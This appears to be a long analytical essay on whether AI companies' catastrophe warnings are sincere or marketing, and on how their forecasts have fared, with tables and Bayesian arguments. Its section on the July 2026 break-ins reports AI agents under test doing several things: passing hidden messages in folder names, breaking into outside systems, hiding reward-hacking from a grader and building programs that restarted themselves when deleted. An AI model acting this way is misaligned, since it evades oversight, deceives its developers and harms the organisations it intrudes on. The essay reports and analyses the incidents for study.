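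Swoboda and colleagues doubt that a company would scare the public to get favourable treatment, because a frightened public may demand harsher rules than the company wanted. Alexander, a blogger who takes the danger seriously, calls such a plot "incredibly dumb". But a company that expects regulation anyway has a good reason to help write it. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to want public favour and the chance to set the terms of their own safety procedures. Anthropic replied that it had been asking for regulation for several years. This counts against the idea that it took up the cause to promote its share sale, but doesn't rule out that it was seeking favourable rules throughout.

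*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks has also asked why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down. That is a fair question for anyone who says the industry is moving dangerously fast. The usual answer is that a company that slows down alone loses customers to rivals that may be less careful. This explains why a sincere company might want everyone to slow down together, but an insincere one could use the same answer as an excuse for doing nothing.

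Altman partly accepted Sacks's point. He wrote in September 2026 that companies should coordinate on safety without waiting for legislation, and that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be", ABC7 reported. Later that month an OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. How well the pause answers Sacks depends on how long it lasts and how much business OpenAI loses because of it.

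### Attention taken from present harms

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that the industry was "once again" discussing existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, while giving less priority to present dangers. Her example was military AI, which she said armed forces already use to kill people. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, adds data centres and the executives' own enrichment to the list of present concerns. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, is more concerned about corporate power. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, quotes her as saying that three or four companies are concentrating economic and computing power "while public conversation is diverted toward science-fiction scenarios".

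The complaint is at least as old as the extinction statement. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disagrees with. Swoboda and colleagues break the argument behind such complaints into causal claims. Talk of extinction is supposed to increase hype and investment, let technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, let companies steer public discussion towards the future, and make politicians legislate for future AI. The argument also depends on the assumption that these effects distract people from the harm AI does now. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

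The evidence mostly goes against critics who say the warnings give executives influence over policy and distract from present harms. Executives in other industries have long dominated policy debates while usually playing dangers down, so AI executives' influence probably comes from their money and position rather than their warnings. Governor Newsom of California signed bills on deepfakes even as he vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. Grunewald's 2023 essay *Attention on existential risk from AI* found that interest in AI ethics grew or held steady as talk of extinction spread, judging by Google searches and funding for organisations that work on present harms.

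These examples show that people kept paying attention to present harms, but not how much more attention those harms would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some distraction is possible, since a regulator who spends money on removing bias from training data may do nothing about extinction, and vice versa. Their co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, so critics of the warnings may want evidence from someone else.

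*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. The experiments ran in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the tone would be the same for each subject.

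Participants then rated present harms such as bias and misinformation. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI could cause these harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how ratings differed between people who had read the extinction headlines and the control group. Because the researchers tested 69 hypotheses, they corrected for the chance that some results would look significant by luck.

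| Experiment | Rating of present harms | Difference after extinction headlines | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Capability (1–5) | +0.18 | Yes |
| May | Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 | No |
| May | Impact (1–10) | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| June | Capability (1–5) | +0.12 | No |
| June | Capability (1–10) | +0.14 | No |
| June | Likelihood (1–10) | +0.07 | No |
| June | Impact (1–10) | +0.11 | No |

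The only sign of distraction is the fall in perceived impact in the May experiment, which the larger June experiment did not reproduce. The June figures imply a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as big as May's. The headlines did raise people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. In the June experiment, people still rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

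So reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people care less about bias or misinformation, at least for the few minutes an experiment lasts. But Shoker was complaining about priorities, and the experiments measured concern. Asking participants about present harms also reminded them of those harms, a prompt that newspaper editors and Senate committees don't get. People could remain just as worried about surveillance while Congress held hearings on superintelligence instead. To test whether warnings shift priorities, researchers would have to count hearings, news stories and enforcement actions before and after a wave of warnings like the one in September 2026.

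Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that talk of extinction has not produced sustained public pressure, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, talk of extinction doesn't move the public enough to be much of a distraction. A cynical company might still prefer the subject because few voters will act on it.

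The developers' other statements don't fit a strategy of distraction very well. Job losses are among the harms that most worry the public in Hoes and Gilardi's surveys, and Amodei has done more than almost anyone to publicise them. The Associated Press lists uncontrolled hacking by AI among the subjects companies would be more comfortable avoiding, yet Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their models' break-ins themselves, and Amodei's September warning was about AI agents taking over computers. The distraction charge is more convincing for military AI, surveillance and the environmental cost of data centres.

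Critics who accuse developers of both distraction and regulatory capture also need to explain how a developer could want both, since distraction is supposed to reduce regulation and capture to increase it. A developer could want both if it favoured strict rules on biological weapons that it already follows, and no rules on its data centres' water use. This accusation is more specific than either charge alone, and people could check it against the bills each company supports and opposes.

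### Do the speakers believe it?

President Trump has called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China, the Associated Press reported. The warnings are a hoax only if someone knows they are false. The supposed motive also fits Anthropic badly, because Amodei wants to deny China advanced chips, and Beijing publicly attacked him that September for his proposals to curb Chinese AI. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated".

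Alexander replies that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun for their work on deep learning, both began warning the public in 2023, Hinton after leaving Google. ABC7 notes that Alan Turing predicted in 1951, when there was no AI industry to promote, that machines would eventually take control.

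Academics have some self-interest too. Vinsel originally complained, in part, that researchers win grants by taking a technology's most dramatic claims seriously, and people who study AI safety benefit if AI seems dangerous. But this can't explain the answers of most people in the survey, whose own work would probably face more restrictions if governments shared their fears. Their answers show that informed people can believe the warnings without being paid to, but not that any particular executive believes them.

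There is more direct evidence about Amodei. Alexander links to a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion in which Amodei debated with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others how to deal with the risk from superintelligence. At the time he didn't work in the technology industry, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he mainly worked on safety and hoped AI organisations could cooperate instead of racing. He can't have adopted the fear to sell a product, because he had no product in 2013. But a person can change in thirteen years, and wealth gives people new reasons to hold old beliefs.

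Several of the industry's harshest critics accept that the speakers are sincere. Jacobin's article says that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith, and attributes their employer's behaviour to the belief that if conscientious people don't build AI, worse people will. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, thinks that AI leaders are sincere zealots whom the public should stop treating as authorities. He finds their scenarios implausible partly because launching nuclear weapons requires several people to act, and because banks keep offline backup records. Whether or not he is right about that, it is consistent to think the warnings are false without thinking they are marketing.

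Sincere warnings can also work as marketing without anyone planning it. Suppose a hundred people want to start AI companies, and investors fund the ten who make AI sound most important. Some of those ten will probably honestly believe that AI could destroy the world. The industry would then have a larger share of such believers than the general population, because investors had selected them. If this happened, showing that Amodei held his views in 2013 would clear him of lying but would not show that his views are free of commercial influence, because investors might have chosen someone else if he had been calmer about AI.

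### Telling a sincere warning from a sales pitch

A developer's action is evidence of sincerity only if sincere developers are more likely to take it than insincere ones. Suppose a listener thinks a developer is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. If 90% of sincere developers and 60% of insincere ones would warn of catastrophe before a share sale, a warning should raise the listener's estimate that the developer is sincere from 50% to only 60%. Now suppose that 20% of sincere developers, but only 1% of insincere ones, would delay a profitable model for a year because of the danger. A delay should raise the estimate from 50% to about 95%. Economists call such an act a costly signal, because an insincere party would find it too expensive to imitate.

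Some employees have given evidence of their sincerity by risking or giving up large sums of money. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares, according to Alexander, who says Coxon probably gave up millions too. It would be very odd for either to do this as part of an advertising campaign. Their sacrifices are weaker evidence that the executives who stayed, and became much richer by doing so, are sincere.

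Executives' private remarks can help show whether they believe their own warnings. If the warnings were marketing, one would expect executives to sound more frightened in public than among colleagues, but Coxon reported the opposite. In a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press, while expressing fear elsewhere. This is one former employee's account. Emails disclosed in court are better evidence because their writers weren't addressing the public, and Altman's 2015 messages to Musk show that he worried about AI before he had an AI product to sell.

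The timing of the September 2026 warnings is much less informative, because it fits both a sales pitch and real alarm. The warnings came shortly before a share sale and the American midterm elections, but also after several break-ins by AI models and Coxon's resignation. A warning issued when it was likely to lose the company a large contract would be easier to interpret.

The choice of harms may reveal more about a company's motives. A company that wanted only to advertise would forecast dangers that make its models sound brilliant, and would say little about the chance of those models giving patients bad advice or leaking customers' files. A sincere forecaster would predict embarrassing failures too, and would lower a forecast when the evidence weakened, even if the frightening version attracted more attention. Amodei had softened his tone about jobs by May 2026, which is a small point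 in his favour, but forecasts of job losses were also making AI unpopular, so he had a commercial reason to soften them.

Developers can also show that they mean their warnings by supporting rules that would restrict them more than their competitors, such as a rule that lets the government block the release of only the few most powerful models. Their support is most convincing when the rule is likely to pass, because they give up nothing by praising a bill that has no chance.

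## How accurate have the forecasts been?

The forecasts need checking against events, because a forecaster's sincerity doesn't determine whether a forecast is right. Few have reached their deadlines. The table lists eight of the more specific ones and how each stood in early December 2026. Several are about what AI will be able to do rather than the harm it will cause, but many harm forecasts depend on them, since AI has to be able to do work before it can take it over.

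| Made in | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI: people could use models like GPT-2 for fake news, impersonation, abuse, spam and phishing | None | No strong evidence of misuse by November 2019 | Wrong about GPT-2, better about later models |
| January 2025 | Altman: AI agents "may" join the workforce and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Little visible change by then | Missed, though hedged |
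| March 2025 | Amodei: AI will be writing 90% of code | June to September 2025 | About 50% at Anthropic that autumn, over 90% in September 2026 | About a year late at Anthropic |
| March 2025 | Amodei: AI will match Nobel Prize winners in many fields (70 to 80% confident) | March 2027 to March 2029 | Not yet due | Open |
| May 2025 | Amodei: AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20% | May 2026 to May 2030 | US unemployment of 4.0% in November 2026 | Open, with little sign of it |
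| 2025 | OpenAI: AI will be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 | End of 2026 | OpenAI's agents solved a famous mathematical problem | Far too cautious |
| April 2026 | Anthropic: Claude Mythos Preview is a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws | Immediate | Outside tests found a jump in exploiting flaws | Right about exploiting, unclear about finding |
| September 2026 | Amodei: a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the internet | March to September 2027 | Not yet due | Open |

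### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version. It explained why in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), whose seven authors included Dario Amodei. They feared that people would use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision". The announcement doesn't contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", which people often associate with GPT-2.

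*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported that the reaction to GPT-2 from researchers who work on language software was mostly negative. They thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract media attention.

OpenAI then released larger versions in stages to study the effects of each before releasing the next (*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019). When it released the full model in November 2019, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that misuse was possible by training GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. But readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next size down, so the final delay held back a model whose text was only slightly more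 credible.

OpenAI dropped its precaution after nine months and no well-known wave of misuse followed, so the precaution is a weak explanation for why the warning looks wrong. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI at the time, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but doubted that "all the fanfare was warranted". OpenAI's longer-term forecast was better. In August 2019 it predicted that the problems of large models would "grow, rather than diminish, over time". In May 2024 it announced that it had shut down five covert influence operations that were using its much better models to write posts and articles, though none had gained much of an audience. The kind of misuse OpenAI had described did arrive, but about five years later and with less effect than the 2019 announcement might have suggested.

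### Ninety per cent of the code

In an interview on 10 March 2025, Amodei predicted a world where AI writes 90% of the code (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). "I think we'll be there in three to six months," he said, adding that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of it. He didn't specify whose code he meant.

If Amodei meant all code across the industry, he was wrong. After the six months had passed, ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* judged that the forecast was nowhere near coming true industry-wide. Even Google put the AI-written share of its code at 50% in late 2025 and 75% in 2026, according to TechSpot.

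A more charitable reading is that Amodei meant Anthropic's own code. Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, checked this about seven months after the forecast in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* Using public remarks and conversations with Anthropic staff, it estimated that AI wrote about half of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. A minority of teams had reached 90%. Amodei had just told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei replied "on many teams".

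By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebase, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). Anthropic later said in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). If these measures are comparable, the forecast came true at Anthropic about a year after its latest deadline. Redwood Research's estimate of 9 to 15 months from the original prediction was also slightly too early.

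Missing by a year is not bad for a change this large. The share had been in the low single digits in February 2025, a month before Amodei spoke, and few people outside the industry would have guessed that it could pass 90% within two years. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) describes saving the forecast to laugh at in March 2026, but concludes that AI was probably generating at least 90% of new code by then. It still calls Amodei's remarks facile, because much of that code was for programs nobody would otherwise have written.

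A high AI share of code doesn't necessarily mean that programmers have lost work, which matters to anyone who took the forecast as a warning about their jobs. If programmers write as much code as before and AI writes nine times that amount, AI's share is 90% and no programmer has lost any work. The volume of code is also a poor measure of its usefulness. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but in a poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that they were getting about four times as much done.

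### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic claimed that the model was much better than earlier models at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them, a claim outsiders could test. By restricting access, it also implicitly forecast that general release would lead to serious attacks.

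Sceptics suspected that Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview was a repeat of GPT-2. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted one who complained that Anthropic was advertising a powerful model that others couldn't evaluate. But the British government's AI Security Institute did evaluate it, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "a step up over previous frontier models", with the clearest gains in simulated multi-step attacks.

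The most thorough review of the public evidence is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The review separates two skills that an attacker needs. The first is finding a weakness in a program, such as a place where too much input spills into the wrong part of the computer's memory. The second is building an exploit, the precise input that uses the weakness to take control of the machine.

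For exploits, Epoch combined about fifteen tests into one index and plotted models' scores over time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had argued that the two models were equally good, which Epoch attributed to some testers using an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview and to several tests being so easy that both models scored close to the maximum. In one of the British institute's harder simulations, the April version of Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model completed it at all.

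The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But these organisations were also spending far more on looking for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with the same budget. The start-up AISLE reported that even small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than earlier tools. Epoch concluded that the model's practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were most serious, which saves the people checking the reports a lot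 of time.

A seven-month jump may be less dramatic than it sounds. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model fit the trend, given its size and the time that had passed. This explanation of the jump doesn't contradict Epoch's measurement of it. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin put himself at "50/50" after critics accused him of being too alarmist about the model.

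Anthropic's claim was right about exploits but unproven about finding flaws, a much better result than OpenAI's with GPT-2. The implied forecast of attacks is harder to judge, because Anthropic didn't release the model widely. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was considerably worse at exploits than the April version of Mythos Preview, so its launch without a catastrophe, which critics pointed out, doesn't settle the question. The fairer test will come once criminals can download a model as good as Mythos Preview and remove its safeguards. Epoch thinks wide access would force companies to repair flaws much faster to avoid a big rise in successful attacks.

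### The break-ins of July 2026

Warnings that people might lose control of AI are much older than today's AI developers. According to ABC7, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned less than a decade after Turing that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and that humans wouldn't be able to stop them. For most of the time since, nobody could check such warnings, because no machine could act independently for long enough to escape human control. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 were the first large-scale events that resembled what the warnings described.

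*Halloween 2026* (2026), an issue of The Batch, an AI newsletter that is generally sceptical of alarm, reports that OpenAI was testing agents on tasks that required them to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a secret code. Agents that got stuck found they could leave each other messages in folder names on an internal service. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate posted more than 70,000 messages and files and assigned each other work. Around 700 of them broke into Hugging Face and carried on even though they recognised that the intrusion was unethical. They also built programs that restarted themselves when deleted.

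Other developers had smaller incidents. Claude models got into three organisations' systems, partly by exploiting weak passwords. Google's Gemini models found or guessed their way into three companies' systems, though Google reports that they stopped each time before finishing. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 changed a real website's database.

These events fit the warnings in several ways. The agents ignored limits they understood, gained access they didn't need for their assigned task, cooperated without permission and resisted deletion. They did some of this for the reason Wiener gave, since they were pursuing an objective nobody had intended. Many of the people who dismissed loss of control as science fiction would not have expected this by 2026.

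But the agents had a narrow aim. Most had already obtained the right answers by cheating, and they kept attacking Hugging Face to learn how to hide the cheating from a check that OpenAI's grader didn't perform. OpenAI blamed training that had rewarded cheating, tasks that were impossible to finish, and agents copying one another's goals. A skilled person could have found the flaws the agents used. OpenAI also had monitors that would have caught the breach more than a day earlier, but it hadn't turned them on for these tests. The Batch concludes that developers need better engineering and safety practices, not a pause.

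The incidents are therefore good evidence that AI agents can act against their developers' wishes, but much weaker evidence that people would be unable to stop them. A forecast of catastrophe also depends on future agents being more capable and safeguards not keeping up. Amodei (2026) argues this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He imagines a swarm as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more skilled, and worries that in 6 to 12 months it "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

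His forecast covers March to September 2027. Because it is conditional, a working internet that October wouldn't refute it. Testers could check the swarm's skill separately by releasing the best agents into a large, sealed copy of part of the internet, but they would still have to decide what share of the copy's computers counts as "the entire internet".

### Skills and their effects

Developers have predicted what AI will be able to do better than they have predicted its effects on society. AI came to write 90% of Anthropic's code, though later than predicted, and the claims about Mythos Preview held up fairly well. Developers have sometimes underestimated what AI would be able to do. *2025 in AI predictions*, a graded collection of forecasts, includes OpenAI's expectation that AI would be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and of more significant ones from 2028. On 8 September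 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had settled whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down, a problem with a $1 million prize. A mathematician who had been working on the problem with AI tools suspected that OpenAI's model had learned from his drafts, but either way the discovery was bigger than OpenAI had expected for 2026.

The forecasts of social effects have been less accurate. GPT-2 didn't flood the internet with convincing lies. Altman wrote in January 2025 that agents might "materially change the output of companies" that year. A year later, Cal Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* discussed why they hadn't.

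The jobs forecast is the most important one not yet settled. HRD America reported in December 2026 that American unemployment was 4.0% in November, slightly below the 4.2% of May 2025, when Amodei made the forecast. The employment studies described earlier have conflicting results, but even the largest fall that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, 13% in some occupations, is much smaller than the loss of half of all entry-level white-collar jobs.

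Still, it's too early to call the forecast wrong. Amodei gave a range of one to five years, so eighteen months without a large rise in unemployment rules out only the earliest part of that range. The unemployment rate would have to rise six percentage points in the next three and a half years to reach the lowest level he forecast by May 2030. It rose almost that much in less than two and a half years between May 2007 and October 2009.

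One reason for the difference is that developers can measure trends in AI's abilities and see new models before anyone else. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his colleagues first noticed steady improvement when models cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and predicted that it would continue at far higher budgets. Developers have no comparable advantage in predicting whether a bank will reorganise its offices, whether criminals will bother to use a new tool, or what Congress will do. At Anthropic, AI took over most of the coding without putting most of the engineers out of work. Amodei remarked in September 2025 that people thought his forecast had failed "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers".

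Eight forecasts are too few for a firm comparison, and skills are easier to test than social effects. Developers' interests don't seem to explain all the timing errors, since forecasters with no AI to sell have made similar ones. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that, on the quantities it could measure, AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in the group's own scenario for 2025. The collection of graded predictions for 2025 also consists mostly of overestimates, though its author notes that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect fast progress.

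### What a quiet period can prove

The Brier score measures the accuracy of any forecast that states or implies a probability. It is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. Redwood Research interpreted Amodei's "three to six months" as a 65% chance that AI would be writing 90% of Anthropic's code within six months. It wasn't, so his forecast scores 0.65², or about 0.42. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. He was more explicit about AI as clever as Nobel Prize winners, giving it a 70 to 80% chance. Taken as 75%, that forecast will score about 0.06 if it comes true by March 2029 and about 0.56 if it doesn't.

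Scores like these reveal very little about catastrophe forecasts. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of catastrophe over some period and another gives 25%, and nothing happens. Their scores are 0.01 and 0.0625, so the calmer forecaster appears to have won easily. But both had said that nothing would probably happen. The calmer one gave a quiet period a probability of 0.90 and the other gave it 0.75. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours one forecaster:

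0.90 / 0.75 = 1.2

A listener who began undecided between the two forecasters should now be about 55% confident in the calmer one. If the periods are independent, it would take 17 quiet ones in a row to favour that forecaster by 20 to 1. Except in the case of extinction, which would leave no one to compare the forecasts, a single catastrophe would favour the gloomier forecaster by 0.25/0.10, or 2.5 to 1, cancelling about five quiet periods.

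The forecasts also cover long periods. Hubinger's figure of over 10% was for a decade, and Amodei's 25% has no time limit. If the two imaginary forecasters meant a decade, with the risk spread evenly over it, one year without a catastrophe would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.02. So the world's survival since the extinction statement of 2023 is hardly any evidence against a forecast of 25%.

Forecasters can be compared sooner on smaller events than on disasters. Suppose that at the start of 2026 a worried forecaster had given a 50% chance that AI agents would break into an outside company's systems without instructions that year, and a sceptic had given 10%. The July incidents would favour the worried forecaster by 5 to 1. These numbers are invented, because developers who warned about loss of control seldom gave probabilities for smaller events that might come first. The 5 to 1 would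 apply only to forecasts of break-ins, since two people who agreed about the chance of a break-in could still disagree about whether it would ever lead to a disaster.

### Vague words, moving dates and selective memory

Forecasts are often hard to grade because their wording is ambiguous. Amodei's prediction about code was wrong for the industry and for Anthropic's merged code, but perhaps nearly right if one counts every useful script that Claude wrote and someone ran once. Redwood Research thought most listeners would not understand the prediction that way. The jobs forecast is also ambiguous, because Amodei didn't define entry-level white-collar jobs and no official statistic counts them. Words such as "may" and "could" make grading even harder, since a forecaster can claim credit if the event happens and point to the hedge if it doesn't.

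Some forecasters have also postponed their dates. Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". In 2025 he thought digital superintelligence might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure", which gives that forecast until the end of 2026. Amodei's dates for AI on the level of Nobel Prize winners have been steadier. In March 2025 he expected it in two to four years, and in January 2026 he wrote that it might be one to two years away or considerably further. His earliest date has therefore stayed at about 2027.

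Forecasters tend to remember their own records generously. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that the technology had advanced about as he had expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That is a fair summary of a long trend, but an error of a year or two would make a six-month forecast wrong, and it matters a lot for a forecast about jobs within one to five years. Others have declared success before the deadline. Morris reported in May 2025 that the investor Kai-Fu Lee had called predictions that AI would displace half of all jobs by 2027 "uncannily accurate" at a time when American unemployment was close to 4%.

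Critics can be selective too. They will conclude that developers always exaggerate if they consider GPT-2 and the missed deadline for code but overlook how badly OpenAI underestimated what AI would discover in 2026.

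## What do the warnings do to a developer's credibility?

Hardly anyone will compare Amodei's forecast about code with Anthropic's securities filing. Most people judge a warning partly by who gives it and what that person seems to gain. Psychologists have studied such judgements since at least the early 1950s. In 2026 polling, a large share of Americans feared AI and distrusted the companies that make it.

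### Speaking against one's own interest

For *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave people a newspaper interview about how much power the courts should have. In some copies the speaker was a convicted drug dealer, Joe "The Shoulder" Napolitano, and in others he was a prosecutor. When Napolitano argued for more lenient courts, he didn't persuade readers, and opinion moved slightly the other way. When he argued for tougher courts, he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor. Readers could believe Napolitano without thinking well of him because they saw that he had no selfish reason to ask for longer sentences.

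In *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978), Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken distinguished two reasons to doubt a speaker. Speakers have a knowledge bias if their background has distorted their view of the facts, and a reporting bias if they know the facts but tell the audience what it wants to hear. In their study, students read a politician's speech in favour of protecting the environment from a polluting company. The speech changed more minds when the politician's business background or business audience had led students to expect the opposite position. Students who thought he was pleasing an audience of environmentalists doubted his sincerity.

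People suspect AI executives of both biases. According to Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric*, Mark Pincus, who founded the games company Zynga, thinks the people building AI are "so close to it" that they lose perspective, which would be a knowledge bias. (Pincus has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, so he has a conflict of interest himself.) Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, suspects a reporting bias. In Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), he described the warnings as part fundraising, part self-justification and probably "a little part ego, too". Proof that Amodei feared AI before he had anything to sell is a good reply to Dowling but not to Pincus, because a sincere, long-held fear can still be mistaken.

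A developer that warns about its own product is also less clearly acting against its interest than Napolitano was in calling for tougher courts, because the warning may make the product sound powerful. Axios observed in September 2026 that critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing" when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development.

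Speaking against oneself can lose its advantage once someone points out what the speaker might gain. Lawyers often reveal damaging evidence about their own client before the other side can, and in mock trials this usually limits the damage. Lara Dolnik, Trevor Case and Kipling Williams, in *Stealing Thunder as a Courtroom Tactic Revisited* (2003), found that it stopped working when the opposing lawyers told the jurors it was a tactic. David Sacks and President Trump do something similar when they call the developers' warnings fear-mongering or a hoax. If the mock trials are a guide, these accusations could weaken the warnings even if the accusations are unfair.

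### How much a warning should count

Under Bayes' rule, a warning multiplies the odds that a developer is sincere by the rate at which sincere developers warn divided by the rate at which insincere ones do. With the rates of 90% and 60% used earlier, this ratio is 1.5, so a listener who saw a 50% chance that the developer was sincere would now see a 60% chance. If warnings were so damaging to developers that only 10% of insincere ones gave them, the ratio would be 9 and the same listener would end at 90%.

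Nobody knows how often sincere and insincere developers warn, so listeners have to guess. A cynic might think that 90% of insincere developers warn, because fear helps sell products, and that only 60% of sincere ones do, because the rest worry about causing panic. The ratio of the sincere rate to the insincere rate is then two-thirds, and the same warning lowers the cynic's belief in the developer's sincerity from 50% to 40%. One speech can therefore make a developer more credible to some people and less credible to others, even if they all reason correctly.

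Repeating the warning adds little, because a developer with a commercial reason to give one speech has the same reason to give more, so the speeches aren't independent evidence. If they were, ten speeches, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would give odds of about 58 to 1 in favour of sincerity.

Most listeners care more about whether AI is dangerous than about whether Amodei means what he says. Suppose a sincere developer would warn 90% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it weren't, while an insincere one would warn 60% of the time in either case. The table shows how a warning should change the estimate of a listener who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the danger was real.

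| Listener's belief that the developer is sincere | Chance that the danger is real, after the warning |
|---|---|
| 100% | 90% |
| 50% | 68% |
| 20% | 57% |
| 0% | 50% |

If listeners are sure that a developer is insincere, its warning neither strengthens nor weakens the case for danger. A sincere warning is equally uninformative if the developer would have given it whatever the facts were, which is why Pincus's complaint matters even if nobody is lying.

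### Fear of AI and trust in its makers

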